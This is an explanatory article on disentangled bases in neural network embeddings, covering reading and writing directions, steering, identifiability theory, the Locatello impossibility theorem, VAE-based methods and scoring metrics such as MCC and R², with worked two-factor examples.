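# Disentangled bases in learned embeddings: recovering one coordinate per factor, and using it to control model outputs

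## Embeddings, factors and the choice of axes

A disentangled basis is a set of axes for a neural network's embeddings in which the coordinate along each axis depends on only one property of the input. An embedding is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that a trained network computes for an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, at its output or at one of its inner layers. Together the numbers carry a great deal of information about the input, but a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would name, such as tense, sentiment or the age of a face.

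With one coordinate per property, a researcher could read off what a network represents about an input, and could change one property of the output by changing one coordinate while the network runs. The first question is whether anyone can find such axes from the embeddings alone or with a little extra data. The second is whether having them gives clean control, in which only the intended property of the output changes, since finding the axes does not guarantee this.

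A factor, which many papers call a concept, is a property that varies separately in the process that produced the data. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), this process draws values z for the factors, and an unknown function g turns them into the observation x = g(z). The network receives only x and computes an embedding f(x).

It is not obvious which properties to list as factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a current that heats a resistor. An engineer can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but resistance depends on temperature, and voltage depends on current and resistance, so only two of the four quantities vary freely. A list of two factors and a list of four both describe the circuit correctly, and the embedding alone does not determine which to use.

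### A two-factor example

Suppose that sentences differ in only two respects, sentiment s and tense t, and that a network gives each sentence the two-dimensional embedding

h = s·a + t·b, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8).

The embedding is h = (s + 0.6t, 0.8t). The second raw coordinate depends on tense alone, but the first mixes both factors. A first coordinate of 0.6 could come from a neutral sentence in the past tense (s = 0, t = 1) or a mildly positive one in the present (s = 0.6, t = 0).

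The mixing comes from the choice of axes. Anyone who knows a and b can still recover s and t from h. Any two vectors in the plane that are not parallel can serve as axes, so there are infinitely many ways to describe the same embeddings. With a and b as axes, the coordinates of h are s and t.

The network's behaviour does not single out one set of axes either. If the next step multiplies h by a matrix W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the product unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) makes this replacement in trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity of two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of an embedding's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. A language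 model has the same freedom at its output, where the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) depends on the dot product of the embedding with a vector for that token. Multiplying the token vectors by an invertible matrix and the embeddings by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Angles and distances between embeddings are therefore weak evidence about factors unless one has a reason to prefer the axes used to measure them.

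### Reading and writing directions

To get s out of h by a dot product, one needs a vector u that responds to a with 1 and to b with 0. The condition u·a = 1 makes the first entry of u equal to 1. The condition u·b = 0 then requires 0.6 + 0.8u₂ = 0, so u₂ = −0.75. For tense, the vector v must satisfy v·a = 0 and v·b = 1, which gives v = (0, 1.25). A positive sentence in the past tense, with s = t = 1, has h = (1.6, 0.8), and the two vectors read it correctly:

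u·h = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and v·h = 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

A factor's writing direction is the vector added to the embedding when the factor increases by one unit. Its reading direction is the vector whose dot product with the embedding gives the factor's value. Here a and b are the writing directions, and u and v are the reading directions. Reading sentiment with a instead of u would give s + 0.6t, which is 1.6 for the sentence above. The extra 0.6t is cross-talk from tense, which arises because a and b are not perpendicular. If they were perpendicular and of unit length, each factor's reading and writing directions would be the same.

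The writing direction a depends only on sentiment, but the reading direction u also depends on b, so the correct direction for reading sentiment changes if the network starts writing tense along a different line. If a and b are the columns of a matrix A, the reading directions are the rows of A⁻¹. Analysts of brain signals use the same relation. In *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, the weights that extract a component from the electrodes are its filter, and the inverse transpose of the weight matrix gives its pattern, which is how the component appears across the electrodes.

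Reading and writing directions also transform differently when the axes change. If h becomes Dh, a writing direction w becomes Dw, but a reading direction u must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of D to return the same number. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a type mismatch to add a probe, which is a reading direction fitted to labelled examples, to an embedding.

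The directions of both a and u can be estimated from labelled texts. The simplest estimate subtracts the mean embedding of negative texts from the mean embedding of positive ones. If past and present tense are equally common in both groups, tense cancels and the difference is parallel to a. Fisher's discriminant, a method for telling two groups apart, corrects this difference for the spread inside each group. In the example, only tense varies inside a group, so the spread lies along b. The correction removes the part of a parallel to b, leaving (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.64·u.

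Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions between these two ends in three language models. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that changed the model's behaviour best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected the factor best, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and factor. The distinction therefore matters in real models, where the common practice of adding a reading direction to an embedding is liable to change other factors too.

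### The linear representation hypothesis

The example assumes that factors enter embeddings additively, each along a fixed direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that this holds in real networks. In the notation of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the embedding of an input x is approximately f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + …, where fⱼ(x) is the value of factor j and wⱼ its writing direction. Much of the idea's appeal comes from a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that in the word vectors of a language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The pattern does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

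Researchers use the name for claims of different strength. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) separates additive from directional linearity. Under additive linearity, turning a present-tense sentence into the past always adds the same vector, as in the example. Directional linearity requires only that the change always point along one line, so one sentence may move by b and another by 2b. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every factor has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, transformer language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The weak version is hard to refute, because any factor without a linear direction can be treated as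 an exception.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, factor and data set. They review a supporting study by Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on the model's embeddings told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. So the same factor was linear under only one of its two descriptions.

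Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image networks to see whether a direction estimated in one setting works in another. For the change from two to three, the settings were dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each setting, they matched images of two with similar images of three and measured whether the differences between matched embeddings pointed the same way. The differences aligned more than expected by chance in every network and every setting. A direction estimated in one setting and tested in another beat chance in only 46.9% of cases, and in 18.3% for the change from dry to wet objects. Networks with more consistent directions within settings also tended to share them across settings. The matching is approximate, because it assumes that images with similar embeddings differ only in the factor being changed. Even so, a writing direction estimated on one kind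 of data need not apply to other kinds.

### More factors than dimensions

Two factors fit in two dimensions, but a third, such as formality, adds its own writing direction c. A reading direction for sentiment must then be perpendicular to both b and c. If b and c are not parallel, the only such vector in the plane is zero, so no dot product can recover sentiment without cross-talk. This is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more factors than the embedding has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

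An embedding can hold more factors than it has dimensions if few factors are active at once. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other and let the factor values be zero or positive. If one factor has value 1 and the others 0, the dot products of the embedding with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative results to zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three factors have value 1, the directions cancel, and the embedding is the same as for an input with none of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the dimension, which is how a layer with thousands of dimensions could hold millions of factors. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to recover these factors by rewriting an embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large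 learned dictionary.

A raw coordinate can respond to several factors even without superposition. For example, if two factors are written along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, each raw coordinate responds to both factors, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its embeddings while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of one vector. In the example, adding b to h = (1.6, 0.8) gives (2.2, 1.6). The reading directions now give s = 1 and t = 2, so tense has increased by one unit and sentiment is unchanged. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) sets the general standard that the altered embedding should equal the one the network would have computed for an input that differs only in the target factor. Adding a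 multiple of the writing direction meets this standard when factors enter the embedding additively.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that, in practice, the effect varies a good deal with the factor, the prompt and the layer. One possible reason is that later layers may not use a factor even when it is present in an embedding. For example, a probe can find tense in h even if nothing downstream depends on tense, and in that case no edit along b will change the output.

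### What a recovery guarantee leaves open

Outside constructed examples, a and b are unknown and a method has to estimate them, but many different answers may fit the data equally well. Identifiability is the guarantee that all such answers agree up to a stated set of changes, called the equivalence class. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues state this as a condition on the composed map from factors to recovered coordinates, f(g(z)), which must belong to the allowed class. Three equivalence classes are standard.

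The tightest guarantee allows only reordering and rescaling. A method with this guarantee might return (2t, −s) for the example. A person would then have to determine which coordinate is sentiment, its units, and which end is positive, but could do so by looking at a few sentences. Each coordinate still tracks one factor, and the writing directions still lie on the lines spanned by a and b.

A looser class allows a separate nonlinear change in each coordinate, along with reordering. The method might then return (s³, t³). Each coordinate still represents one factor, but the method does not determine the spacing of the factor's values. For example, adding 1 to the first coordinate raises sentiment from 0 to 1, but from 2 to only about 2.08. To increase a factor by a fixed amount, a user would first have to calibrate its coordinate.

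The third class allows any invertible linear map, usually with a constant shift. The raw coordinates (s + 0.6t, 0.8t) already satisfy it, as do (s + t, s − t). A guarantee of this kind ensures that no information is lost and that a linear probe trained with labels could recover each factor. It does not identify which directions correspond to the factors, which is the goal of disentanglement. Even a linear guarantee requires assumptions beyond a good fit to the data.

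"Agree" also has two meanings, which *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates. Statistical identifiability means that training runs that fit the data equally well give the same coordinates, up to the allowed change. Structural identifiability means that the coordinates agree with the true factors. If every training run on the example's sentences ended with exactly (s + 0.6t, 0.8t), the runs would agree with each other, but the first coordinate would still mix sentiment with tense.

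Only the statistical kind can be measured directly on an ordinary trained model, because its true factors are unknown. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and expressed the average mismatch between their embeddings as a fraction of the embeddings' overall spread. The mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates and 0.131 after the best linear map. The two embedding spaces therefore match better as a whole than axis by axis, though even a linear map does not make them the same.

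## Why fitting the data does not fix the axes

Suppose that a data set has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, and that each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

each of which mixes the two factors in equal parts. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves distances alone. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

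A model with u₁ and u₂ as the real factors can produce the same observations x = g(z) by rotating u back to z and then applying g. Both models give every possible observation the same probability, so no amount of data on x can distinguish them.

This argument depends on the Gaussian being unchanged by rotation. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, which a 45° rotation turns into a diamond. A high value of the rotated coordinate u₁ then leaves only a narrow range for u₂, so the two are no longer independent, and a search for independent coordinates would reject them. Independent component analysis uses this to separate linear mixtures of non-Gaussian factors, but the method no longer works if the mixture may be nonlinear.

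### Independent coordinates exist in any data

In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that a nonlinear map can turn any data with a density into independent coordinates, whether or not those coordinates have anything to do with the factors. Their construction, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Darmois, treats the observed coordinates x₁, x₂, …, x_d one after another:

1. Replace x₁ with y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of all cases in which the first coordinate is no larger. This share is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
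2. Replace x₂ with y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), its rank among only those cases that have the same x₁. This rank is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it is so for every value of x₁, which makes y₂ independent of y₁.
3. Replace x₃ with its rank among the cases that share both x₁ and x₂, and continue in this way to x_d.

The resulting coordinates are independent, and together they determine x.

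Take a version of the sentiment and tense example in which s and t are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the raw coordinates of the embedding are s + t and t. Starting with the raw coordinate s + t gives, wherever s + t is at most 1,

y₁ = (s + t)²/2 and y₂ = t/(s + t).

A sentence with s = t = 0.2 has y = (0.08, 0.5). Raising only tense to 0.6 gives y = (0.32, 0.75), so changing one factor moves both coordinates. Starting with the raw coordinate t instead gives y₁ = t, and y₂, the rank of s + t among sentences with the same t, equals s, so this order recovers the factors exactly. Both orders give independent coordinates from which every embedding can be rebuilt, and nothing in the embeddings indicates which order to use.

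### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result that applies directly to disentanglement. Let z have at least two coordinates, all independent, with a density. Then infinitely many invertible maps f have both of the following properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
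- every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, in the sense that the partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.

The proof reduces every case to the rotated Gaussian. It applies each factor's own cumulative distribution function, which spreads the factor evenly between 0 and 1, and then the inverse of the Gaussian one, which makes it a standard Gaussian. It then multiplies the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and undoes the first two steps. Every step except the multiplication acts on one coordinate at a time, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ equals Aᵢⱼ times nonzero numbers and is therefore nonzero. There are infinitely many such matrices, hence infinitely many such maps.

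For two factors, one matrix in the family has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose both factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and start at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). This point corresponds to the Gaussian values (0, 0), which the matrix leaves unchanged. Raising the first factor to 0.84 gives the Gaussian values (1, 0). The matrix sends these to (0.8, −0.6), and converting back gives (0.79, 0.27). The first coordinate has risen by 0.29 and the second has fallen by 0.23, though the second factor never changed.

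Suppose a method that uses only x returns coordinates that track z perfectly. A different process, with factors f(z), would have produced the same data, and the method's coordinates are completely mixed relative to those factors. The method returns the same output in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Locatello and colleagues state the theorem for independent factors and expect a similar one for dependent factors. They acknowledge that it will not surprise readers who know the earlier result on nonlinear mixtures, but they add an explicit construction of factors that are fully mixed with the original ones. They leave open whether disentanglement can work in practice. The theorem allows any function from factors to observations, and the function that produces the same observations from the mixed factors may be very contorted. A method can therefore succeed if it is biased toward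 certain solutions and the data come from a process of that kind, but the data cannot confirm either assumption.

### What β-VAE and FactorVAE optimise

In the late 2010s most methods for disentangling without labels were variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder maps an observation x to a distribution q(z|x) over coordinates, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. The decoder tries to rebuild x from a sample of that distribution. Training maximises

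E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and here it pulls the encoder's output towards a fixed prior p(z) of independent standard Gaussians.

β-VAE multiplies the divergence by a number β greater than 1. Averaged over the data, the divergence is the sum of two parts: the mutual information between x and z, which is the amount the coordinates convey about the input, and the divergence of q(z) from the prior, where q(z) is the distribution of the coordinates over the whole data set. A large β thus makes the coordinates less informative and also more nearly independent. The designers of FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih, thought the loss of information undesirable. They kept the original VAE objective and subtracted only

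γ · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)),

a quantity called total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent.

Neither penalty distinguishes a disentangled solution from a mixed one. Suppose a model has learned the true factors, with coordinates distributed like the prior, and we apply one of the maps f from the theorem. The new coordinates are still distributed like the prior, so their total correlation is still zero. Because f is invertible, it does not change the mutual information between the data and the coordinates. If the decoder first undoes f, reconstruction is as good as before. The objective therefore has the same value for both solutions, for any β or γ.

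This argument has one gap. The usual encoder, which has a separate variance for each coordinate, cannot represent every distribution that f produces. For instance, a 45-degree rotation turns a Gaussian that is long in one coordinate and short in the other into a tilted Gaussian, which this encoder cannot represent. If VAEs favour particular axes at all, this restriction is a more likely cause than the penalties.

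### How much seed and settings mattered

To test how well such methods work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six VAE variants, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven sets of simple images whose factors are known. Three of the sets were versions of dSprites, a collection of plain two-dimensional shapes, altered with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background. They trained each variant on each set at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models, all with the same network design and ten coordinates. They then used six scores to measure how closely single coordinates matched single factors.

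The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which produces chance differences between otherwise identical runs. A lucky seed at a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky seed at a good one, and no method was consistently better than the others.

Without labels, a user would therefore need another way to recognise a good run. "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested reconstruction error, divergence from the prior and total correlation, and none reliably indicated which models had separated the factors. It also tested choosing settings on one data set, where labels exist, and reusing them elsewhere. With a new seed but the same data set and score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly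 picked model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score also differed.

Better-disentangled models also did not reliably help a classifier learn from few labelled examples. The study measured this by dividing the classifier's accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. It cautions against reading much into the result, because few of its models were well disentangled. The disentanglement scores are also imperfect. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the extended version of the study, reports systematic differences between them.

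The study measured whether the inductive biases of six popular methods happen to suit simple images, and did not test the theorem, which no experiment could refute. The biases suited the images only sometimes, and the study found no way to tell when without labels.

Stronger penalties lowered the total correlation of the coordinates sampled from the encoder. But users normally take the encoder's mean as the embedding, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. Only the variant that penalises correlations between the means directly kept it low. So the coordinates that people use were often not even independent, and independence alone does not fix the axes.

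### The linear Gaussian case

The linear case shows exactly what the data determine and what they leave open. Return to the embedding h = s·a + t·b with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and let s and t be independent standard Gaussians. Then h is Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance matrix describes it completely. If A is the matrix with columns a and b, the covariance is

AAᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

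Unlimited data would determine only the matrix AAᵀ. Replacing A by AR, for any rotation R, leaves this matrix unchanged because ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, so the rotated writing directions fit the data equally well.

The singular value decomposition separates out the part of A that the data do not determine. It writes A as USVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, S holds the amount of stretching along each, and V is a rotation or reflection in the space of factors. V is the basis in which the factors were written, and it cancels in AAᵀ = US²Uᵀ, so the data carry no information about it.

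U and S can still be recovered. In the example, the variance of h is largest, 1.6, along (2, 1)/√5 and smallest, 0.4, along (−1, 2)/√5. Since h = (s + 0.6t, 0.8t), the coordinates along these directions are proportional to s + t and t − s. These are independent and are the 45-degree mixtures from the beginning of this section.

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, argues that the loss of V is not a failure of identification. If the factors are standard Gaussians, any rotation of them is an equally good set of independent factors and leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so V is a matter of notation, like the choice of units. Allen therefore calls a model disentangled when the density of the data it generates splits into a product of one-dimensional densities, each controlled by a single coordinate of the model. By this definition, s + t and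 t − s are the disentangled factors of the example. Allen proves that a linear VAE with a separate variance for each coordinate finds them, up to order and sign, if the stretches in S all differ.

Allen's argument is correct about the distribution of the data, but whether that is enough depends on why the user wanted factors. In the example, the names sentiment and tense are not arbitrary, because a person can put a sentence into the past tense without making it more cheerful. An editor who raises the s + t coordinate to make a text more positive will also shift its tense. Repeated training runs would all find s + t and t − s, so these axes are statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable. The argument is sufficient only for people who are willing to let the distribution define what counts as a factor.

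The condition about stretches also matters, because if a and b had been perpendicular and of unit length, the cloud of embeddings would have been round and the data would not have determined even U.

### Why VAEs sometimes find the factors

Allen also explains how the encoder's separate variances fix the axes. In the linear case, the best encoder for a rotated solution has covariance σ²RᵀΛ⁻¹R, where σ² is the noise variance and Λ holds the variances of the data along the principal directions. If the entries of Λ differ, this matrix is diagonal only when R reorders or flips the axes. An encoder restricted to a diagonal covariance can therefore reach the optimum only at those solutions.

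For a nonlinear decoder the corresponding relation is

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

Here Σ is the encoder's covariance for the input x, d is the decoder, and J and H contain its first and second derivatives. Each off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ is the dot product of two coordinates' effects on the output. A diagonal Σ therefore pushes those effects towards being perpendicular, but only on average and only where the encoder places its samples. Allen suggests that these limits may be why VAEs disentangle inconsistently.

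Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this explanation by replacing the encoder's diagonal Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a more flexible distribution that can tilt relative to the coordinate axes. They kept the penalty and the rest of the training unchanged. If pressure towards independence separated the factors, the flexible model should do at least as well, since it can match the prior better. On dSprites, a disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.19 to 0.10, averaged over ten seeds. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered objects, it fell from 0.53 to 0.18, though the original model's scores varied widely between seeds. Four other scores fell too. This is good evidence that the shape of the encoder, which designers chose for convenience, accounts for much of the disentanglement that people had credited to the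 penalties.

### Restricting how factors combine

If a preference for perpendicular effects can select axes by accident, a method might impose that preference deliberately. This requires an assumption about how factors combine in the decoder, but no labels. The alternative is to recover the axes from paired or labelled data.

The simplest such assumption is additivity. An additive decoder has the form x = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂), so its mixed second derivative ∂²x/∂z₁∂z₂ is zero. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same decoder has the mixed derivative

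½(g₂″(z₂) − g₁″(z₁)),

which vanishes everywhere only if g₁″ and g₂″ equal the same constant. Any other curvature exposes the rotated coordinates as wrong. But if g₁ and g₂ are linear, both second derivatives are zero and the rotated account passes the test. So additivity gives no help under the linear representation hypothesis, because every rival set of axes is additive too.

Additivity is also too strict for many images. When one object hides part of another, the picture is not the sum of two separate pictures. In 2025, Brady and colleagues proposed a looser condition called interaction asymmetry. It lets different factors interact, but in a simpler way than the parts of a single factor do. The complexity of an interaction is measured by the order of the derivatives needed to describe it. An additive decoder has no second-order interactions between factors, while the looser condition can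 allow some if there are no third-order ones. A factor here means a block of coordinates, such as everything that describes one object, so the condition is suited to telling objects apart but does not give separate axes for an object's colour and size.

Additivity alone does not imply perpendicular effects, as the vectors a and b of the running example show. Allen describes additive decoders of this family as more restrictive than perpendicular effects, since they exclude changes such as rotating or recolouring an object. This is true when each pixel depends on only one factor.

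### Functional orthogonality

Simon and colleagues make perpendicular effects the definition of a factor. Their first assumption is that, at every point, the derivatives of the observation with respect to different factors are perpendicular:

(∂x/∂zᵢ) · (∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j.

Allen cites a 2022 proof by Buchholz and colleagues that decoders with perpendicular directions are not identifiable in general. Simon and colleagues therefore add a condition on pairs of decoders that produce the same data. At each point, the two decoders' sets of perpendicular directions differ by an orthogonal matrix R. If R stays constant, to every order of derivative, when factors change one at a time from some point, it must also stay constant when they change together. This rules out, for example, an R that rotates by the angle u₁u₂ near the origin, because that angle is zero along both axes and nonzero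 everywhere else. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by saying that an effect produced only by several factors together would be a mechanism that belongs to no factor.

Their second assumption is that the factors' values can occur in every combination. Formally, the values must fill a bounded region that becomes a full cube after a separate monotone change of each coordinate. The factors can still be statistically dependent.

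Under these assumptions, with smooth (real-analytic) and invertible decoders, any two models that fit the data equally well have the same coordinates, except that the order may differ and each coordinate may be rescaled separately, possibly nonlinearly. The same holds for independent factors with unbounded ranges, if the decoder behaves regularly at the extremes and at most one factor is Gaussian, since two or more Gaussian factors could be rotated together without changing the fit.

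The proof works inwards from the edges of the cube. A map between two valid sets of coordinates must send faces of the cube to faces and edges to edges, so along every edge R must be a matrix that only reorders and flips axes. Such matrices cannot change gradually into one another, so R is constant along each edge. Edges in all the coordinate directions meet at a corner, and the extra condition extends this constancy from the edges to every direction. Because the functions are real-analytic, what holds near one corner holds throughout the cube.

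In experiments with three, six and nine factors, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data, half with a penalty for effects that are not perpendicular. All the models fitted the data equally well, but only the penalised ones came close to the true factors. They did about as well when the factors were dependent as when they were independent. The data was built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments confirm that the theorem can guide training but do not show how often real factors have perpendicular effects.

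There is reason to doubt that factors in embeddings have perpendicular writing directions. In the running example a·b = 0.6, so the directions for sentiment and tense are not perpendicular, although each factor has its own. Under superposition, the factors cannot all have perpendicular directions. An invertible change of axes can also make perpendicular directions oblique without changing the network's predictions. Images at least have a conventional way of measuring angles, based on their pixels.

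The theorem of Simon and colleagues is consistent with that of Locatello and colleagues, which covers arbitrary decoders and shows that unsupervised disentanglement requires assumptions like those Simon and colleagues make. Simon and colleagues nonetheless present their theorem as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

### Altitude and temperature

The assumption that all combinations of factor values are possible strongly affects which factors are selected, as one of the paper's illustrations shows. The position of a ball on a field can be given by x and y or by a distance and an angle. In both descriptions, changing the two coordinates moves the ball in perpendicular directions. On a rectangular field every x occurs with every y, so the assumption selects x and y. If the ball rolled only on a curved track shaped like a quarter of a ring, every distance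 would occur with every angle, so by the same reasoning the factors would be distance and angle. The physics of the ball is the same in both cases, but the factors differ because the data cover different regions.

Simon and colleagues use altitude and temperature as their example of correlated factors. It is usually colder higher up, but a heated room on a mountain breaks the pattern, so they argue that the two can in principle take any combination of values. The theorem, however, concerns the distribution that generated the data. Readings from outdoor weather stations include no hot summits, so the pairs of values fill a slanted band instead of a square, and heated rooms outside the sample don't change that. In an appendix, Simon and colleagues concede that observed data may lack such combinations. They say that their assumption, that the factors can take any combination of values, describes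 the underlying domain and guarantees nothing about a finite data set. In the same appendix they also call it a property of the data set, which is the reading the theorem needs.

Adding a few heated rooms would formally satisfy the assumption, which requires only that each combination of factors have some chance of occurring. But the proof identifies the axes using the edges and corners of the cube, which are the extreme combinations. When factors are correlated, these combinations are the rarest, and a model trained on a finite sample may see almost none of them.

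Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call a set of variables disentangled if setting some of them by intervention leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, once any common causes are taken into account. Colour and shape can pass this causal test even if they are correlated, for instance because a photographer mostly chose red cars, or if some combination never appears in the photographs. Altitude and outdoor temperature fail it, because carrying a thermometer up a mountain changes its reading. Simon and colleagues instead count causally linked variables like these as separate factors as long as every combination occasionally occurs by chance, but they would not count the cars' colour and shape as separate if one combination never occurred.

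## How recovery of factors is scored

Researchers usually test a recovery method on data whose factors they know. They draw values z₁, …, z_d for the factors, generate observations from them, run the method, and compare the coordinates it returns, ẑ₁, …, ẑ_m, with the true values. A score summarizes this comparison in one number, where 1 usually means perfect recovery. Every score is unaffected by some differences between z and ẑ, ideally those that the method's guarantee allows, which define its equivalence class.

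*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi and colleagues) reviews 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and on causal representation learning, which looks for factors that may cause one another. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) appeared in 25 of them, R² in nine, and DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) in two.

### Mean correlation coefficient

Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed MCC for this purpose in 2016, according to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). It pairs each factor with a different recovered coordinate, choosing the pairing π that makes the average correlation as large as possible:

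MCC = max over π of (1/d) · Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|.

MCC ignores the order of the coordinates because of how it pairs them with factors, their signs because it takes absolute values, and their scale and shift because correlation does. It therefore tests for recovery up to reordering and rescaling, which is the tightest equivalence class.

In the running example, the raw coordinates of the embedding are s + 0.6t and 0.8t. If s and t are uncorrelated with variance 1, the first coordinate has correlation 1/√1.36 = 0.86 with sentiment and the second has correlation 1 with tense, so MCC is 0.93. The score is this high even though tense accounts for over a quarter of the variance of the first coordinate, which is meant to represent sentiment. The 45-degree mixtures s + t and t − s score 0.71, and no rotation of two uncorrelated factors with equal variance scores lower, so the practical range starts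 well above 0.

The score also depends on which correlation is used. If the factors s and t are standard Gaussians and the method returns (s³, t³), ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives an MCC of 0.77. Spearman correlation gives 1, because it compares ranks and cubing preserves them. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both versions for this reason: Pearson is unaffected by linear changes to single coordinates, and Spearman by any monotone change. A factor distributed symmetrically around zero has a Pearson correlation of 0 with its own square, so *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which helped to popularise MCC, is too broad in describing it as unaffected by changes to single coordinates in general.

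### R² of a linear predictor

To compute R², one fits the linear predictor Aẑ + b that best reproduces the true factors from all the recovered coordinates together, and measures the share of the factors' variance that it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − (Aẑ + b)‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the mean of z and the sums run over samples, preferably ones that played no part in the fit. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that R² has no lower limit, since a bad predictor can do worse than the mean.

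Applying an invertible linear map to the coordinates leaves R² unchanged, because A can undo the map. In the running example, the raw coordinates score 1, and so do s + t and t − s. R² therefore tests for recovery up to an invertible linear map, the loosest of the three standard classes, and doesn't measure whether each coordinate matches a single factor. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes a correlation-based alternative, weak MCC, which first applies the linear map that best aligns the coordinates with the factors and then computes MCC.

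Correlation and R² are also on different scales. For a single coordinate and a single factor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an R² of 0.81.

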